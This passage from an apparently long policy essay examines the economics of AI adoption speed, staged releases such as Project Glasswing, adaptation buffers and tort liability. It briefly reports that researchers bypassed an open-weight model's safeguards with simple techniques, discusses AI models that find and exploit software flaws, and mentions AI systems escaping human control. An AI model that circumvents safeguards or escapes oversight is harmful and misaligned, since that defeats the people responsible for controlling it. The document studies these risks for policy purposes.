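The new technology's advantage this year, *α* − e^(−*q*), is 0.181, or 18% of output. The yearly chance that a disaster happens and traps the sector, *μλη*, is 0.005. Dividing the advantage by this chance gives 36.3, the largest loss worth risking. Of this, 27.3 (the last term in the formula) is the present value of the output a trapped sector could have had from the old technology. That leaves 9.0 for damage in excess of output. Excess damage of 1 a year has a present value of 50, because it grows at 3% and the discount rate is 5%. The threshold is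 therefore 1 + 9.0/50, or 1.18, and about 9% of sectors should adopt.

If *μ* is 10%, the threshold rises to 1.90 and 45% of sectors should adopt. This calculation isolates the effect of belief by holding the quality gap fixed. But belief takes 16 years to fall that far, and the new technology's quality lead would also grow during that time, so 98% of sectors should have adopted by then.

Adoption is slower still in Acemoglu and Lensman's own illustration. With damages from one to five times output and no quality gap at the start, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. These figures are not forecasts, because Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

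### Why faster improvement can mean slower adoption

In the worked example, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, the opposite of what most people would expect. If *gN* is 4% instead of 3% and *μ* is still 20%, only about 5% of sectors should adopt it.

In a sector with damage of 1.1, a disaster would do harm worth 0.1 more than the sector's output. The present value of that excess is 5 if the technology improves by 3% a year, but 10 if it improves by 4%, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The expected loss from using the technology this year is 0.161 at the slower rate and 0.186 at the faster one, while the gain is 0.181 in both cases. The sector should therefore adopt the slower-improving technology now and wait to adopt the faster-improving one.

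The gain doesn't rise, because the technology is assumed to improve whether or not anyone uses it. A sector that waits loses only the current year's advantage and can adopt a better version later. Improvement without use is a strong assumption for AI. Narayanan argues that products improve through use, and if he is right, waiting would also delay the better version.

The result also requires damage larger than the sector's whole output. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when damage is smaller than output, faster improvement is a reason for more adoption. Damage that large is plausible for a social media platform that spreads disinformation or a bank that sets off a crisis, but hard to imagine for accountancy or translation. The result is therefore a reason for caution only in a few sectors.

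### Firms that count only their own losses

A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would bear itself. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, this private damage is the square root of the damage to society, so a firm whose sector would do damage of 2.25 counts only 1.5. Under this rule, about 20% of sectors in the worked example would adopt at *μ* = 20%, although only 9% should. At *μ* = 10%, all of them would adopt, although only 45% should.

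Firms have their own reasons to wait, however. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of AI adoption by companies, treats full deployment as an irreversible expense on a technology that may soon be out of date. A company can do better by waiting to see how good the technology becomes, or by running a pilot to learn how to use it. This may partly explain why adoption among American firms is still shallow. But the firm is waiting to learn about its own profits, and it may learn enough about them to decide while the harm to others is still uncertain.

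Competition can also remove the reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to go first. Ordinary adoption is only sometimes like this. A hospital can protect its patients from a faulty diagnostic tool by not buying it, whatever its rivals do. But a news site can't protect itself by refusing to publish AI-written articles if all its competitors fill the web with them.

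### Taxes and bans by sector

A government could correct firms' incentives with a tax on using the new technology. The right tax equals the yearly chance of being trapped by a disaster, multiplied by the present value of the damage that the firm would not bear. In a sector with damage of 1.3, of which firms would bear 1.14, the tax at *μ* = 20% would be 4% of output, enough to make those firms wait. The tax would eventually fall to zero if people learned quickly enough that the technology was safe.

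A uniform tax does worse because it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Suppose accountants would do damage of 1.12 and bear all of it, while social media platforms would do damage of 2.5 and bear only 1.05. At *μ* = 20%, the accountants should adopt and the platforms should wait, but without a tax both adopt. The accountants would give up the technology if the tax exceeded 1.5% of their output, while the platforms would keep it until the tax exceeded 3.2%. Any uniform tax high enough to stop the platforms would therefore also stop the accountants.

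A ban can reverse that order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms in low-damage sectors are free to adopt the technology and firms in other sectors may not use it until a set date. They prove that if firms bear less than the full damage, some version of this policy is always better than leaving them alone. The policy resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses, which they cite, but the EU allows those uses under conditions.

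Both policies require a regulator to know roughly which uses are dangerous and to see who is using AI for what. That is difficult with a general assistant, because the same subscription can be used to write an accountant's letters or a platform's fake comments. Liability could make firms pay for more of the harm without a regulator having to estimate it in advance.

### How long a sector stays trapped

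In the model, a sector that can't switch back when disaster strikes is trapped for ever. Most of the case for delay depends on this assumption, because a sector that could escape after some years would lose much less. With the numbers in the worked example and *μ* at 20%, even the sector with damage of 3 should adopt at once unless the trap would last more than about 15 years.

A hospital whose clerks had forgotten how to sort referrals by hand could probably retrain them well within that time. Damage to trust in elections might last longer, as might the effects of going through school without learning to write unaided. The evidence on whether adoption can be reversed covers weeks or months without a tool, so it is little help in judging whether recovery would take two years or twenty.

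How damage grows is almost as important. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows in proportion to the technology's abilities, which makes sense for disinformation, since better writing persuades more people. But a more capable diagnostic system may make fewer mistakes. If damage stayed at its present level while the technology improved, about 77% of sectors in the example should adopt immediately, rather than 9%. Faster improvement would then be a reason to adopt sooner.

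The 60-year path in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration is especially sensitive to its assumptions. They use a discount rate of 4% and growth of 3.8%, and because the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, excess damage of 1 a year has a present value of 500. Their model supports gradual adoption where harm would be large and nearly permanent, but it can't be used to set a timetable.

### Learning about harm by using AI

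Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, though they accept that early use may teach people more.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that society learns whether AI is harmful only by using it. His model has two periods, and in the first the government chooses what share of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals that share.

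Suppose full adoption brings a gain of 1 per period, but also does damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 10% less than the first. If adoption revealed nothing about whether AI is harmful, the government should allow it only when the probability of harm was below a third. Now suppose the probability is 40%, but adoption is reversible and reveals whether AI is safe. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 60% chance that AI proves safe and the economy gains 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.54 on average today. This exceeds the expected loss, so the government should let everyone adopt at once.

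If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more careful and can make a mild pessimist bolder. When the probability of harm is 25%, learning lowers the best first-period adoption rate from 100% to 78%. When the probability is 35%, learning raises the best rate from zero to 46%.

Gans calls the learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning" because it doesn't require anyone to adopt the product. Lab learning never gives the government a reason to speed up adoption. It is a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible, and it makes no difference to the first period if adoption is reversible.

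Environmental economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth developing. But they argued that biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down. They added that even when people can learn only by developing, it matters how much development that takes.

In Gans's model, a trial covering 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of revealing harm. Many real trials are far more informative, which weakens the case for rapid adoption. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Doctors would still have to recognise the cause, but giving the tool to a million more patients would mostly increase the number harmed. Gans's 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends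 small-scale experiments over a pause, which makes more sense if small trials can reveal a lot.

Other harms appear only once AI is widely used. A single bank can't discover in a trial that AI trading agents would all sell at once. Schools can test whether a chatbot helps pupils revise, but not how employers will treat exam results once every pupil has a chatbot. Gans is right that laboratory testing has limits for harms like these, but wide adoption also makes them dangerous.

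Gans adds that preparing for harm can substitute for discovering it early. If a government has already paid for better cybersecurity or unemployment insurance, a harmful use of AI does less damage, so finding out about it early matters less.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning through both use and the passage of time. In their model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its technology but cares less about the harm. They show that when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or wants, society gets the best guaranteed outcome from a cap on how fast the technology may scale up, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The firm can go slower than the cap, and if it does so because it has seen signs of danger, society gains from its knowledge. The regulator still has to estimate the harm and work out the best path from what it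 knows itself.

### How much risk is worth taking

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, and so treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. Few people feel that way about catastrophes. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines the most extreme case, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction.

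If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, it is worth it as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years' consumption. Jones estimates that Americans currently value it at six. That figure rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the figure reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction by then is 33%. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, which limits how much wellbeing consumption can bring, the figure reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the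 risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption.

The answer changes again if AI also helps people live longer. In a second version of the model, using AI carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI only raises growth to 10%, and again if it also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
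|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Risk-averse people are reluctant to gamble their lives for more goods, but much less reluctant to gamble them to live longer. Anyone who argues for delay on grounds of caution therefore has to count the people who would die during the delay.

But Jones's model compares using the AI with never using it, so the 29% is not an argument against a short delay. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. If AI would halve the death rate, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of an extra 0.5% of the population. Leaving aside lost income and future generations, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Jones also considers a 10% chance that everyone dies to be as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Many people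 would see the risk of extinction as worse, and would accept a longer delay to reduce it.

### Workers who cannot borrow

There is a case for slowing automation even if the technology is safe and everyone knows it. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the premise that displaced workers take time to find new jobs and that banks rarely lend to people who have just lost theirs.

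Beraja and Zorzi show that a government should slow automation when it can't give displaced workers enough money directly, even if it doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers who can't borrow need money sooner than firms do. If the market interest rate is 4%, a firm regards $1,000 now and $1,040 next year as equally good, but a cashier who has lost her job and can't get a loan might give up $1,200 next year to have $1,000 now. If the firm automates a little later, workers like her keep more income in the years when they need it most, and they gain more than the firm loses.

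Beraja and Zorzi fit the model to the American economy, including the wages of different occupations since 1980. Without intervention, automation would be half complete after 16 years, and the best policy extends this to 22. The tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, far below the 4% in their 2022 working paper, so the estimated benefit is sensitive to how they build the model.

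The government could instead supplement displaced workers' wages. It would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 to match what that worker gains from the tax. In total, this would cost far more than the United States now budgets for its comparable programme. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) also finds that temporary taxes on trade and technology can improve welfare by giving workers time to adjust.

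These models suit automation that leaves displaced workers other occupations to move into. If AI replaced workers in most occupations at once, a delay would let people keep their income for longer but would not help them find new work. But AI could also displace workers much faster than earlier machines and software did. More people would then need to borrow at the same time, which would strengthen the case for slowing adoption.

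### The facts that would decide

The best adoption path depends heavily on how soon a harm would show itself. In the worked example, a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and gradual adoption is best, with 9% of sectors adopting immediately and the rest following over about 16 years. If a disaster would arrive within two years on average, a short, strict delay is better. No sector should adopt for the first four years, but all of them should have done so by year seven.

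Past technologies differ widely in how long it took to learn about their effects. A hospital group could test Epic's second sepsis model within months, while evidence on social media and wellbeing took well over a decade to gather. A short trial could therefore settle much of the uncertainty about AI that advises hospital staff, but a few years without visible harm would be weaker evidence that AI companions are safe for children.

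Whether slower adoption helps also depends on the source of the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. Slowing down can help with risk from progress by leaving more time to prepare for each advance, but it can make the risk that builds up over time worse. For example, if criminals already have a capable open-weight model, a bank that waits another year to adopt AI defences is exposed to their attacks for another year.

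Acemoglu and Lensman concede that nobody has good estimates of the quantities in their model. Some would be fairly easy to obtain. A hospital that worked without its AI tools for a week each year would learn how hard it is to switch back, and researchers could ask people who had lost jobs to AI whether they were able to borrow. Estimating the damage that AI might do in each sector would be much harder, but a government would need that estimate to decide which sectors should wait.

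## Staged release and the use made of the time

A developer can slow the spread of a new model by giving some people access before others, without waiting for anyone to estimate the damage in each sector. In a staged release, access widens in steps from a few vetted users to everyone, with time between steps to learn and prepare. CrowdStrike now sends out its updates in stages to catch faulty files early, while AI developers have mostly staged releases to let people who defend against a dangerous ability use it before attackers can.

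### Staged release and its alternatives

Structured access limits who may use a model and for what. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests to the model. It can screen those requests, give different customers different permissions, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. A staged release ends once everyone has the model, but structured access can continue for as long as the model is in use.

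Others favour releasing early and often, arguing that society learns what a technology does by using it and that people adjust more easily to several small improvements than to one large one. OpenAI has long defended its releases this way. The argument resembles Gans's case for learning through adoption, and it works best for harms that people notice quickly and can fix. Lawyers soon find out if a chatbot invents court cases, and the developer can then improve it. But if a model can break into hospital networks, criminals may be the first to learn this through use. Vetted users can't teach a developer everything either, because they behave better than the public and so reveal little about how others will misuse a model.

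Staged release of AI models goes back to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first published only a version with about a twelfth as many parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own model of the same size. Researchers used the nine months to test how credible readers found the model's text and how well software could detect it. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much of the harm OpenAI feared, so its uneventful release is poor evidence that the delay prevented harm.

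### Project Glasswing

The largest test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

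Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it added about 150 more. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new group as spanning more than 15 countries and several neglected industries, such as power, water and health care.

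The public got a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. A government order took it offline three days later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an older model to answer Fable 5 users' questions about cybersecurity or biology. Most of the new model's abilities therefore reached everyone through a staged release, while its hacking abilities remained under structured access.

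Those limits now look permanent. Security workers can apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took its present form in October.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks |
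| Specialized | Attack tests on power grids or flight systems | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for the highest level together with the US government. The members of Project Glasswing move to that level automatically.

### How many flaws were fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's update of that day, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), doesn't give the number they had fixed, but it does include some encouraging examples. For instance, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic published too little for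 outsiders to check.

Better figures exist for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quoted the company's public count of 1,596 flaws reported to the projects' maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and maintainers had patched 629, so the patched share had risen from 6% to only 12%.

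Over those 23 weeks, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149 new ones. The rate of patching did not rise, since maintainers had already patched 421 flaws by around the end of August. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 that remained in November, even if they received no more reports.

The backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers don't announce, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those will be false alarms. If half the reports were not worth fixing, the rest would still take more than a year and a half to fix. But the count of fixed flaws may be too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's itemised ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws when its headline figure was 421. Among flaws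 that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but he used Anthropic's records.

In its May update, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the later counts unless the average covers only flaws already fixed. If maintainers fixed the three easiest of ten flaws in two weeks each and left the other seven for a year, the average for fixed flaws would stay at two weeks until the year was over, even though most of the flaws were still unpatched.

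The work was slow because people had to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was, write to the maintainer, and design and test a repair that didn't break anything else. By November, outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code did much better, because they could change it without waiting for a volunteer to reply. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic product used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws.

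A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's figures don't cover installation.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic expected to have more time before other developers caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the company estimated in April that another developer would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. In June it said that many other companies would have one within six to 12 months.

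OpenAI came close within a month. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models on the 32-step simulated break-in that it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the first two models, but the results show that Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could complete the attack. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. However, the public version had strict safeguards, and OpenAI let only vetted defenders use the model with fewer.

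In August the Chinese developer Z.AI released an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Using simple techniques, Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but America's standards agency also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag.

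Attackers could therefore download a model close to Mythos Preview four to five months after Anthropic announced it, sooner than the April estimate. This doesn't quite refute the June estimate, which concerned many companies, but attackers need only one company to publish its weights. Around the end of August, Garrity counted 2,096 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had heard about but had not confirmed as fixed.

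The project still had value despite these numbers. The flaws existed whether or not Anthropic looked for them, and fixing one in Firefox protects everyone who updates the browser. But a company that could patch its own products got a much longer head start than a volunteer with hundreds of reports to read.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

The time between stages is useful only if people use it to reduce the harm that the next stage could do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how they might do so. It defines societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. A staged release gives others time to adapt, but it isn't adaptation in this sense because it changes who has the ability.

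In their account, harm follows a chain of events. A developer creates an AI ability and it spreads. Someone then uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that has wider effects. Society can avoid the dangerous use by making it harder or more costly, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the effects. If a criminal wants to send staff convincing fake emails written by AI, a company can avoid some attempts by not publishing its employees' addresses. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and by giving few of them access to secret files. If the criminal steals the files anyway, false documents among them will make the theft less useful.

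One of their main examples is an attack on critical infrastructure by a small group with AI's help, and a power grid shows how the parts fit together. The expected loss is

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success.

Suppose there would be 40 attempts over some period, one in ten would succeed, and each success would do $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $200 million. Then suppose that countries agree to pursue such groups together, which deters a quarter of the attempts. The grid's operators use AI to find and patch flaws, which halves the chance of success. They also rehearse restarting the grid, and hospitals install backup power, which together halve the damage. The expected loss falls to 30 × 0.05 × $25 million, or $37.5 million. No single measure cuts the loss by more than half, but together they cut it by more than 80%.

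These numbers are invented, and in practice the measures may overlap. But the example shows why some of the delay can still be useful when patching is slow. A hospital can install a backup generator as a barrier to failure without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, and the generator also helps in a storm. Anthropic's May update likewise recommended controls that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good records of network activity.

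Bernardi and colleagues expect society to repeat a cycle of three steps. People assess the risks, choose responses, and then carry them out and measure whether they worked, which starts the next assessment. For the grid, assessors might begin with AISI's simulated attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so they would have to treat success there as evidence of danger mainly to badly protected systems. The operators would then compare the cost of patching, spare equipment and rehearsals with the loss each would prevent. After carrying out their choice, they could time a practice restart to see whether it was faster.

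Project Glasswing went through the first step quickly because the model was good at finding weaknesses in software, but it slowed down at the third, where maintainers had to make the repairs. This kind of delay is familiar. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments and others took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

The scheme also covers harm without an attacker. In another example, companies and public bodies come to rely on AI for important decisions because each finds it efficient, until nobody can oversee those decisions effectively. Avoiding this harm could mean a barrier to use, such as keeping AI out of some roles until it has proved trustworthy. Defending against it could mean human review and audits.

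Staged release does much less to slow this kind of dependence than to protect against hacking. An insurer that has to wait two months for the newest model can build its claims department around the previous one. To add years to *D*, the time a sector takes to become heavily dependent, developers would have to hold back every model good enough for the work, including the ones already on sale. The delays in 2026 lasted weeks or months, which can help a defender who needs a few months but is too short for a legislature that needs several years. The EU's high-risk duties will have taken more than six years from proposal to application.

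### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner defines an adaptation buffer as the gap between the most advanced models and the ones that have spread widely. During that gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues for using the buffer because the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls fast, even though the best model at any time is expensive to train. Bernardi and colleagues cite GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, an ability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. A government that wanted to keep the ability from terrorists permanently would have to watch more and more people ever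 more closely. Toner thinks this would be ineffective and dangerous to freedom, and that society should instead prepare for the ability to spread.

There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide access to an ability, or forecasters can foresee it earlier. If open-weight models follow the leading models by five months, and experts can clearly foresee a new ability three months before the leading models have it, the buffer is eight months. Another three months of foresight would add as much as another three months of delay, without keeping a product from anyone.

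Delay is getting harder to achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models released in 2026 matched the hacking abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

A developer that restricts its own model doesn't necessarily lengthen the buffer. If Z.AI would have finished GLM-5.3 in August whatever Anthropic did, Project Glasswing changed who had a strong model between April and August, but not how long the period lasted. Restricting a model adds time only if it slows rivals, for example by denying them the model's answers to train on. Even without extra time, it matters whether only defenders have the tool during the buffer or attackers have it too.

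Toner acknowledges that preparation may fail. Someone might discover a technique that makes older, widely available models much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning. Critical infrastructure may also be too hard to overhaul in time. She limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Who gets in first

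In a staged release, someone has to choose the first users, and in June 2026 the US government helped choose them. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

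OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from businesses and cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default. The company used the preview partly to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. That is a sensible use of 13 days, but it is not societal adaptation. Even by Anthropic's optimistic average, patching one serious flaw takes longer than that.

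The arrangement may last in some form. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release.

Selecting users one at a time invites favouritism. Early access to a general-purpose model is worth a lot even to a company with no interest in security, because the model can also write software and analyse markets. A government could use early access to reward its supporters, and a developer could use it to reward its best customers. Most of Project Glasswing's launch partners were large American technology companies. Choosing them made sense because billions of people use their software, but it also gave powerful firms a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy.

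An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that extraordinary government limits on AI need strong justification because they are so burdensome. Controls on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and inspection, and they were enforceable only because a weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck once a developer has published the weights. This objection is stronger against permanent limits than against a 13-day preview, though a short preview can still be unfair.

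Published criteria would reduce the unfairness but not end it. Anthropic now lists the evidence it wants from applicants, such as professional certificates or a record of discovered flaws, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But it can still withdraw access at its own discretion. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body would have no products to sell, and it could publish the reasons for its decisions and hear appeals.

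### Those who have to wait

An organisation outside the first group may be worse off than if nobody had early access. Competitors with early access can protect themselves, and attackers may then turn to the easier target. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced security tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, or one in a thousand of those who need the tools if the total is 200,000.

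Membership matters less when one organisation's repair protects many others. A small clinic without access to Mythos can still benefit from a safer version of Windows if it installs the update. But the clinic may also run an old booking system that a local firm wrote for it, and none of Anthropic's partners will inspect that. A government that wanted to protect such organisations would have to either pay someone to check their systems or help them buy different ones.

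People can also get some protection without being given the model. Since August, some Anthropic customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. As Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains, users receive a description of each flaw and a suggested repair but can't ask the model to write an attack. If this structured access to the model's results had existed in April, far more defenders could have taken part in the first stage at little extra risk. They would still have had to trust Anthropic with their code, which some companies and governments would refuse to do.

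Organisations waiting for Mythos could also have started with models on general sale. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many of these could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### When the delay ends

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning in June. He thinks they no longer believed that anyone could restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users. The release of GLM-5.3 two months later largely proved him right about the future. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards once developers publish a model's weights.

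But a delay can be useful even if it is certain to end. In April, defenders had a tool that few attackers could match, and some used it well. Open-weight models do change how developers should plan for the delay. A developer can't promise to wait until maintainers have fixed every serious flaw, because a rival may publish a similar model first. It would do better to assume that the delay will be short and have defenders start with the repairs that protect the most people. Maintainers can't prioritize well if they receive thousands of reports and disagree with half of the "serious" ratings.

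The money also has to go to repair, where the work is slow. At the start of Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits paid for finding flaws faster, but the shortage was of people to fix them. A further $35 million in August also came as credits, though partly for patching and for automating parts of the process. Credits can help a maintainer write a repair, but she still needs time to review it. Many open-source projects have few or no paid staff, so a grant for someone's salary, paid before the model arrives, might get more flaws fixed than the same sum spent on finding them.

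## Liability and insurance

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can slow adoption without anyone choosing the pace, unlike a staged release, in which a developer or a government decides how long everyone else waits. A developer that expects to pay for its product's mistakes has a reason to test for longer, charge more or wait until the product is safer. A hospital that expects to pay when its AI system misses a tumour has a similar reason to hold back, whatever the developer does.

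Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability under tort law, which lets victims sue over wrongs done to them, suits AI better than a tax on risk would. Nobody can say in advance how much risk a given model adds, but after an accident people can often trace the harm to one system and its developer. A government can tax carbon, by contrast, because it knows roughly how much damage each ton adds, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

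### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, people who cause harm pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and would apply strict liability to frontier AI too. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. It is usually strict, so the injured person must prove the defect but not carelessness, though American courts often judge a product's design by a test close to negligence.

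The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how soon a product comes out. Suppose a developer has run every test that a court would think reasonable, and its medical chatbot will still do $30 million of harm a year while earning $20 million. Under negligence the developer owes nothing, so it releases the chatbot. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $10 million a year, so it waits until the chatbot is safer. Weil adds that strict liability rewards a developer for inventing new safety measures, whereas negligence requires only the established ones.

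However, waiting may be a mistake. If users gain $100 million a year from the chatbot beyond what they pay for it, strict liability keeps a product off the market that would make society $90 million a year better off. This problem is most serious for free or cheap products, because their developers collect little of the benefit but pay for all of the harm. Weil proposes subsidising the benefit while still charging for the harm. But to set the subsidy, a government would have to measure the benefit, which may be no easier than measuring the risk.

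In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people, but would make it somewhat stricter for AI. If a model's behavior closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless.

### Harm larger than the firm

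Even strict liability fails when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost is $100 million. A firm with $10 billion in assets can lose only that much, so its own expected cost is $10 million. If it gains $50 million from the release, it goes ahead, although society loses $50 million on average.

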